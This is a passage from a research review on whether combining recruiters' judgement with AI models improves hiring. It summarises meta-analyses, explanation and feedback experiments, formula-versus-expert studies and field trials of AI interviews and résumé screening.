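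Middle performers who used that version improved from 70% to 80%, while those who used either of the others gained about 4 points. Six of the eight people who used that version beat the assistant's 75%. On average, these eight achieved complementarity with a model stronger than themselves, which is rare and fits the theory that the person and the model must be good at different cases. Eight people is a very small group, but an employer could try the same idea. If its recruiters reliably spot unsuitable applicants but often miss good ones with unusual CVs, a model that recommends too many people may help them more than an equally accurate one that recommends too few.

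### Newer models

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative, and its search ended only months after language models came into wide use. There was some reason to expect later studies to be more encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract their results. The October 2026 version covers 420 peer-reviewed papers and 1,955 results. To check the work, they had another company's model review random samples of 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions about which papers to include matched the agents' in 83% of cases, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked.

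| Comparison | Meta-analysis of 2024 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Hybrid and the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The two meta-analyses share almost no studies but show the same pattern. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that people have become worse at using AI. Removing eight unusual experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, but the loss was still statistically significant.

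Lift was again larger when the AI was stronger than the person. When the person was stronger, hybrids no longer beat people alone by a wide margin. This second result casts some doubt on the 0.46 figure from the earlier studies and is consistent with what happened to the best Stall Catchers players.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a figure for the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the hybrid outperformed the AI working alone. Those 171 may also be unrepresentative, and the results mix accuracy with other measures such as speed and creative quality. The newer studies offer some support for dividing the work. Hybrids in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had more lift and performed better relative to the stronger party. Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others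 in many ways.

### Explanations, confidence and feedback

Before these meta-analyses, researchers had hoped that explanations would help people recognise a model's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues noted that earlier studies had mostly tested this with models far more accurate than their users. They therefore ran experiments with 1,626 people, using examples chosen so that person and model were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw the model's answer with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

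In Bansal and colleagues' study, human–AI teams were more accurate than either people or the model alone in all three tasks, but adding explanations to the model's confidence didn't significantly improve accuracy. People shown explanations accepted more of the model's recommendations, whether right or wrong, so the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The study also tested explaining only the model's answer when it was confident and the alternative as well when it was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

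Their result shows that complementarity is possible when neither party is much stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis also found that explanations made no significant difference to lift or complementarity, and neither did showing the model's confidence. In the newer studies of generative AI, however, explanations were associated with more lift. As with the highlighted biographies, the explanations may have changed only how often people followed the model.

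In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think that these studies gave people too little chance to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that the typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 gave such feedback. The table compares human–AI hybrids with the better of the human or the AI alone, in studies with and without feedback.

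| Studies | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which give the likely values under the researchers' statistical model. The true values for both positive estimates could be zero or negative. The contrast in the second row is more convincing. In studies with explanations, the data were 21 times as likely if feedback mattered as if it didn't. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. Seeing both the model's reasons and the right answer may help people learn which reasons to distrust.

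None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies might explain this pattern. Only 24 results came from studies with both explanations and feedback. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly, and note that feedback helps only when it is accurate and timely. Feedback in hiring is slow because a new employee's performance takes months to judge. An employer could let recruiters practise on past applicants instead, but the selective labels problem would mostly limit the examples to people it had hired.

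An experiment with human resources managers gives another reason not to rely on explanations alone. In *Explained, yet misunderstood*, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) showed 410 managers in Germany a copy of part of a real recruitment dashboard. It ranked one applicant first with an A grade and gave no reason, although lower-ranked applicants matched the required skills much better. Each manager then saw a second version with one of three explanations: the features that mattered most, what would have changed the ranking, or the general ranking criteria.

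The managers found the dashboards more trustworthy, clear and useful with each of the three additions. But they mostly did no better on five factual questions about what the dashboard showed. Among managers who rated their own knowledge of AI as low, those who saw what would have changed the ranking went from 2.9 right answers to 2.4.

Only managers who rated their knowledge as high and were shown the important features improved significantly, from 2.0 correct answers to 3.4. Kalff and Simbeck warn that this group had scored unusually low on the original dashboard, below equally knowledgeable managers in the other groups, so some of its gain may be a return to normal. All participants also saw the original dashboard first, so practice could have affected the results. The experiment shows that managers can like an explanation without understanding the recommendation any better, but it didn't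 ask them to choose applicants.

### Formulas and judgement in personnel selection

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas in hiring long before employers used AI. Kuncel and colleagues pooled 17 studies from work and education that compared formulas with expert judgement. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and later results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

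| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Suppose half of all applicants would do the job well and an employer hires the 30% with the highest predictions. If predictions and performance both follow a bell curve, the figures for job performance imply that about 71 of every 100 people hired using the formula would do well, compared with about 63 using expert judgement and 50 with random hiring.

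The formula had the higher correlation in all nine samples that measured job performance, even though the experts sometimes had more information about the applicants. Some of the formulas averaged the scores with equal weights, so even a simple model can outperform experts in hiring.

Kuncel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to inconsistency. An expert may give great weight to one applicant's past achievements and hardly any to another's. Earlier research found that experts' judgements contain little or no useful insight beyond what a formula captures, so this variation is unlikely to improve their predictions. A formula that imitates an expert's usual weighting even predicts better than the expert does. When recruiters override a model using only the data it already has, their changes are therefore probably mostly noise.

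The studies are old and mostly small. Formulas can also fit chance patterns in the data used to create them. The strictest correction for this eliminated their advantage for two of the five outcomes but did not reverse it for any. In one of the nine job-performance samples, the figures for the formula and the experts came from different meta-analyses.

Kuncel and colleagues also thought the true gap was larger, partly because employers hire only some applicants, which narrows the range of ability in the data and weakens correlations. Sackett and colleagues later showed that the usual corrections for this narrowing were often inappropriate and had inflated many estimates in personnel selection. Kuncel and colleagues made no such corrections, so this criticism has little effect on their comparison, but it makes the larger gap less certain.

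The advantage of formulas is less consistent elsewhere. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

The experts in these comparisons didn't see the formula's prediction before they decided, so the research compares human-only with model-only decisions and doesn't test hybrids. It does support using a formula to combine the recruiter's interview score with the other data, which could include a model's prediction. According to Berger and colleagues, complementarity is well documented when independent human and AI judgements are combined statistically. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that adding even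 one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved the result, because people and models made different errors.

Combining the recruiter's and the model's assessments with a formula would help less in hiring if both read the same CV and make the same mistakes. Many employers may also resist it, since decision-makers tend to dislike formulas that reduce their autonomy. Letting recruiters help choose the weights, or make limited adjustments to the result, preserves some autonomy and still leads to better decisions than combining the assessments by judgement.

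## Evidence from working recruitment

Unlike laboratory experiments, field studies can follow real applicants into real jobs, and five such studies are relevant to hybrid hiring. In two, help from an algorithm or an AI interviewer improved hiring results, and in two others a model judged candidates better than recruiters did. None of the five compares human-only, model-only and hybrid decisions, so none can show complementarity.

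| Setting | Human-only | Model-only | Hybrid | What the study can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job test for service workers | yes, before the test | no | yes | lift |
| Résumé screening for software engineers | yes | yes, for candidates the model approved | no | how the model compares with people |
| Recorded interviews for technology jobs | yes | yes | no | how the model compares with people |
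| AI voice interviews for customer service jobs | yes | no | yes, with AI interviewing and a person deciding | lift |
| AI interview reports for junior engineers | no, recruiters always had a résumé score | no | yes | the value of the extra report |

Hiring can improve because recruiters get better advice about the information they already have, or because they get new information. If an employer makes better hires after introducing an AI interview, the improvement may come from information that a human interviewer could also have collected.

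### Managers who overruled a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test covered computer skills, personality, reasoning and workplace scenarios. An algorithm trained to predict success from the answers rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers had this rating as well as the résumé and interview, and could still hire whomever they preferred.

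The firms introduced the test at different times in different locations, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed just over 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to last a year. Longer stays mattered to the firms because they paid for several weeks of training and the median worker left after only 99 days.

This is lift, with retention as the measure of a good hire. But the test also gave managers new information, so the gain doesn't show that they got better at judging the information they already had. The firms also chose to buy the test, presumably because they expected it to help, so other firms might gain less.

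Hoffman and colleagues then looked at what happened when managers went against the ratings. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one went unhired. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and number of jobs.

Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the manager hires three greens and two yellows. Each of the two yellows got a job ahead of seven greens, which makes 14 exceptions. Hiring five yellows would have made 50, the maximum, so the exception rate is 14/50, or 28%. The actual average exception rate was 22%.

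Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above average, their hires stayed for about 6% less time. The test also helped more at locations that followed it more closely. According to the published estimates, it lengthened stays by about 45% where the exception rate was one standard deviation below average, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation above.

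This pattern could arise even if the exceptions weren't mistakes, because a manager might hire yellow applicants in a month when the green ones happen to be weak. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared people hired as exceptions with higher-rated applicants whom the same manager had passed over that month and hired later. The passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Managers seem to have been wrong more often than right, at least when they overrode a red rating.

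Managers might also have been accepting shorter stays in return for better workers. The data include output per hour for about a quarter of hires, and it was no higher among those hired by managers who made more exceptions.

The biggest weakness is that the data don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow one, that hire looks like an exception. The results held when Hoffman and colleagues used only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

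No firm hired strictly by the test, so the model-only condition is missing. This matters because the test's three colour ratings left managers with many choices. The average pool had 260 applicants, about 125 of them green, and the firms hired about 19%. Even a manager who made no exceptions would have had to choose roughly 50 people from the greens. If interviews helped managers choose well among them, such a manager could have done better than the test alone. The study doesn't test this, but the possibility suggests a sensible division of work, in which the test sets the shortlist and the manager chooses from it.

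Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting discretion mainly for managers who make many exceptions. They warn that this could demoralise people, and that managers' private information may be more useful in complex jobs. The managers in their study mostly didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Candidates whom the model chose and screeners rejected

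*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) compared a model with people who could read the same résumés, whereas a job test adds new information about the applicant. A large company had trained the model on four years of applications for software-engineering jobs to predict who would get an offer. In the experiment, the model scored about 40,000 new applications and approved about 800, each with at least a 10% estimated chance of an offer.

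A random half of the approved candidates automatically got an interview. The other half went through the usual human screening. The interviewers and candidates didn't know about the experiment.

For half of the candidates the model approved, screeners worked as usual. They interviewed about 50% of these candidates and rejected about 30%, while about 20% withdrew. The other half got automatic interviews. Cowgill could not identify exactly which of them the screeners would have rejected, but could estimate that group's average results by comparing the two halves. With about 400 candidates in each half, automatic interviews added about 120 interviews. An estimated 37% of these led to an offer, which is about 44 people whom the company would otherwise have missed.

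These candidates were 14% more likely to pass their interviews than candidates whom both the model and the screeners chose, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added or deleted per day. This measure is crude, although the company reviewed all new code and didn't reward people for writing more of it.

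Candidates approved by both the model and the screeners did worse than candidates approved only by the model. If the screeners' approval contained useful information, the candidates with both approvals should have done better.

The model also did better when Cowgill limited it to the same number of interviews as the screeners. But it made only the screening decision, and the company's interviewers still decided who got an offer. The experiment provides little evidence about candidates whom screeners liked and the model rejected, because Cowgill didn't assign them at random.

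Cowgill's experiment had no true hybrid condition, but one step came close. Before the model's recommended candidates were automatically interviewed, screeners learned of the recommendation and said whether they agreed. Excluding withdrawals, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 60% when they judged similar candidates without knowing the model's choice. Knowing the recommendation therefore reversed about 25 of every 40 rejections. The remaining disagreements did not affect who was interviewed.

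Screeners also rated these candidates from 1 to 5. Their ratings predicted who would pass the interview, but did not improve the prediction once Cowgill accounted for the model's score. If the screeners had been allowed to reject the 15% whose selection they still disagreed with, they would probably have turned away candidates as good as the rest. But they gave their ratings after learning the model's choice, so the ratings may leave out some of what they would have noticed on their own.

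Cowgill argues that a model trained on a company's past decisions could outperform the screeners who made them because the screeners were inconsistent. If they had always rejected graduates of less prestigious colleges, the model would have had no evidence that any of these graduates could pass an interview. Because screeners occasionally let some through, the model could learn that they did well. Most of the gain came from such candidates, including those without a referral, previous experience or an elite degree.

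If recruiters start following a model closely, their decisions become more consistent, but they interview fewer applicants the model scored low, so it has less data to learn from. The employer would then have to interview some of these applicants deliberately to check whether the model's scores for them are still accurate.

The experiment covers one job at one company, and several comparison figures are still blank in the 2020 draft. Even so, it is good evidence that experienced screeners can have nothing to add to a model given the same résumé.

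### Recruiters and an AI system scoring the same interviews

People might have more of an advantage in interviews, where they have to judge how someone speaks and thinks. Avery, Ip and colleagues tested this in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), using a field experiment run by Monash University and others. They advertised real programming, web design and content creation jobs in the United States and got 3,296 applications. Some applicants had to record answers to interview questions without an interviewer.

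Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately scored the same 1,019 interviews. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' scores at predicting whether applicants had found a job, whether they were employed and how senior they were. The AI scores were also at least twice as predictive as measures based on CVs.

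Recruiters' scores, and how well those scores predicted later employment, varied with the time of day. A candidate's first answer also strongly influenced the scores for later answers, and recruiters gave most candidates similar scores, which made it harder to tell them apart. All three problems were smaller in the AI tool's scores. These are failures of consistency, which Kuncel and colleagues blamed for experts performing worse than formulas.

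The experiment includes human-only and model-only judgements but none that combine the two, so it can't show lift or complementarity. The AI tool's advantage didn't come from having more information, because it and the recruiters worked from the same answers. An employer could use data like these to test whether averaging the two scores predicts better than the AI score alone.

Later employment is also an imperfect measure of ability. Avery and colleagues report that most Fortune 100 companies use this AI tool. If other employers screened the same people with similar tools, the AI scores may partly have predicted how those tools would score them. Getting a job elsewhere also doesn't show how well someone would have done the job on offer.

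Recorded interviews also reduced the number of applicants who continued with their application by 53% compared with no interview, while live online interviews reduced it by only 20%. Recorded interviews put off many of the best-qualified applicants, and deterred women more than men. An employer could therefore judge the remaining applicants more accurately and still make worse hires, because good applicants have left.

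### AI voice interviews followed by human decisions

An AI system can collect information and leave the decision to a person, instead of advising on the decision. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested this with a recruitment company that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview by an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview by a human recruiter. The remaining applicants could choose, and 78% of them chose the AI.

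Human and AI interviewers followed the same guide, and applicants then took the same language and reasoning test. A human recruiter always made the decision, using the interview and the test results. After an AI interview, the recruiter worked from the recording and transcript.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87.0 | 97.3 | 12% |
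| Started the job | 56.3 | 66.2 | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 46.2 | 54.2 | 17% |

The company's recruiters hadn't expected this. In a survey after the experiment, 36% predicted that the AI interviews would lead to fewer offers, and only 15% predicted more. Similarly, 48% predicted worse retention and 13% predicted better retention, while 61% expected lower-quality interviews.

For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers than human interviews and eight more people still employed a month later. By comparison, only about 53% of offers after human interviews led to someone who was still there after a month. This suggests that recruiters made better decisions after AI interviews. If they had simply lowered their standards, they would also have made more offers, but the extra offers should have turned out worse than usual.

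Random assignment also partly solves the ground-truth problem. Nobody knows how many applicants were suitable, but the proportion is about the same in both groups. If a suitable applicant is one who would stay for a month, recruiters found about 17% more of them after AI interviews than after human interviews. This assumes that being interviewed by an AI didn't itself affect whether people stayed.

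Among people who started work, about 82% stayed at least a month, whether an AI or a person had interviewed them. The AI interviews led to more hires of about the same quality. The revised *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) also reports that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

The transcripts suggest that the AI interviews gave recruiters more information. About half of the AI interviews covered at least 10 of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. Human interviewers more often stopped early after deciding that an applicant didn't meet a requirement. Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants interviewed by the AI, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test.

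Recruiters might also have been fairer or more careful after AI interviews because they were judging a conversation they hadn't taken part in, whereas after human interviews they judged someone they had talked to themselves. This could be true even if the AI's questions were no better. Having some recruiters judge interviews conducted by their colleagues would help separate the two explanations.

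Recruiters made the final decision in both conditions, so the experiment can show that this division of work beats recruiters doing everything, but not whether their decisions were better than the AI's would have been. It also covers only one recruitment company and one kind of job, and Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post with the company after the study ended.

About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical problems. Recruiters took about twice as long to review AI interviews as human ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The longer reviews reduce the time saved, but they may be one reason the decisions were better.

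### What an interview report adds to a résumé

AI interviews have something more definite to check when the job is technical. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of *Better Together*, reports two experiments with micro1's interviewing system. In the larger one, 34,493 people applied for a single junior front-end engineering job.

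The researchers randomly assigned 8,957 applicants to ordinary screening, in which recruiters saw each résumé and a score based on its keywords. They invited the other 25,536 to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes, and about a quarter completed it. Recruiters then also saw a report that rated each person's skills. From each group, recruiters shortlisted 35 people for a final interview with a hiring manager, who didn't know which group each candidate came from.

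The widely quoted gain of 20 percentage points compares these two groups of 35. If people who didn't turn up are counted as failures, 19 passed after AI interviews and 12 after ordinary screening. Although there were many applicants, the difference is only seven people, and a gap this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. Adjusting for differences between the finalists raises the estimate to 26 points and lowers the probability of a chance result that large to 3% (p = 0.03).

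The AI interview also changed whom recruiters considered. Recruiters could shortlist applicants who hadn't completed it, but they didn't. Completing a long interview may be a sign of wanting a job. Among applicants who completed the interview and failed it, 21% reported a new job on LinkedIn within five months, compared with 16% of those who never completed it.

The smaller experiment avoids this problem, because all 1,108 candidates had already completed the AI interview. They had applied for four technical jobs, and the researchers randomly assigned each candidate to recruiters who either could or couldn't see the interview report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. With 140 finalists, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time.

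Recruiters who saw the report chose people with somewhat lower résumé scores but stronger skills, which is better evidence that the information in it helped. The résumés were often misleading. In the larger experiment, about 21% of people who completed the interview had listed a required skill but showed no knowledge of it. An independent developer checked 180 of the AI's skill ratings and agreed with 96% of them on whether the candidate had shown any skill.

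Neither experiment had a human-only condition without a score, or a model-only condition in which the AI ratings chose the shortlist. In the smaller experiment, finalists whom the AI rated at least mid-level on every skill passed about 54% of the time, compared with 46% of everyone shortlisted with the report. A rule that picked only candidates with such ratings might have done better than the recruiters. But recruiters had also chosen these finalists, so the comparison is only suggestive.

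The gains also shifted work from recruiters to applicants. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 53 hours on interviews for each hour recruiters saved.

In both the Philippines trial and the micro1 experiments, recruiters combined the interview with the other information themselves, so neither can show whether people or a formula would combine them better. Results from Cowgill and from Avery and colleagues suggest that it would be unwise to assume people are better at this.

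### Testing current language models

Many employers can now use a general-purpose language model to screen résumés without training anything. Measuring its accuracy still requires knowing how candidates turned out. Castleman and colleagues note that earlier tests of accuracy compared language models with human ratings or past hires, both of which reflect recruiters' mistakes.

Their own tests used constructed résumés. Many of the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, chose the better candidate less than 95% of the time. The models also often picked one of two equally qualified candidates when they could have declared a tie. Larger and newer models generally did better.

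*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) uses a similar approach with four models with publicly available weights, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.6 wrote 14 résumés that contained exactly the qualifications required for 14 jobs, and edited versions brought the total to 210. The researchers assume that a good screener should at least shortlist everyone with all the required qualifications. They had each model judge each résumé 20 times to check whether its decision changed. This test can show that a screener is unreliable, but not whether the people it selects would do the job well.

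Aka and colleagues also tested whether their language model's interview ratings helped predict who passed the final human interview, using data on 4,372 past candidates for 183 roles. They trained one statistical model on the résumé score and other ordinary information, and another on the same information plus the AI ratings. They then measured how often each model ranked a randomly chosen candidate who passed above one who failed, where guessing gives 50%. Adding the AI ratings raised this from 62% to 79% for junior jobs and from 78% to 86% for other jobs.

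The AI interview was therefore most useful where résumés gave the least information. But recruiters had already selected all of these candidates, and might sometimes have told the hiring manager what was in the AI report.

### Decisions that recruiters regard as their own

All of these comparisons assume that the model gives its advice at a clear point. In everyday recruitment, its influence may start much earlier. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) is based on interviews with 22 US recruiting professionals between September and December 2025. All of them had used generative AI in hiring, with tools ranging from ChatGPT to specialised software that summarises job interviews.

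The recruiters generally said they had the final say, and that AI either made no decisions or did only minor tasks. But they used it to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for scoring interviews and summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the information on which recruiters base their decisions.

Conformity and override rates can't measure a model's influence when it makes no recommendation. Suppose a language model summarises an interview and leaves out a candidate's explanation for a career break. The recruiter reads the summary and rejects the candidate because of the break. The summary contributed to the rejection, but the recruiter had no recommendation to accept or override.

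A recruiter who reads a summary instead of listening to the candidate may have less to add, because they have less private information and what they know is more likely to overlap with what the model knows. Surati and colleagues found a risk that recruiters, especially junior ones, would lose skills. Some recruiters distrusted applications because so many candidates used AI to write them, and relied on "vibe checks" instead. These general impressions are private information, but they probably don't predict job performance.

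Many recruiters felt they had to use these tools because their managers expected it, they felt pressure to get more done, and candidates were using AI too. Yet they reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

These are the recollections of a small group, most of whom the researchers found by contacting 560 people on LinkedIn. They show why an employer may struggle to measure how accurate recruiters are without AI, though not how often AI changes a decision or whether the change is for the worse. A recruiter who appears to be working alone may have used a language model to write the job criteria and interview questions and to summarize the answers. To get a real baseline, the employer would need to record which AI tools recruiters used at each of these steps and have some recruiters work without any.
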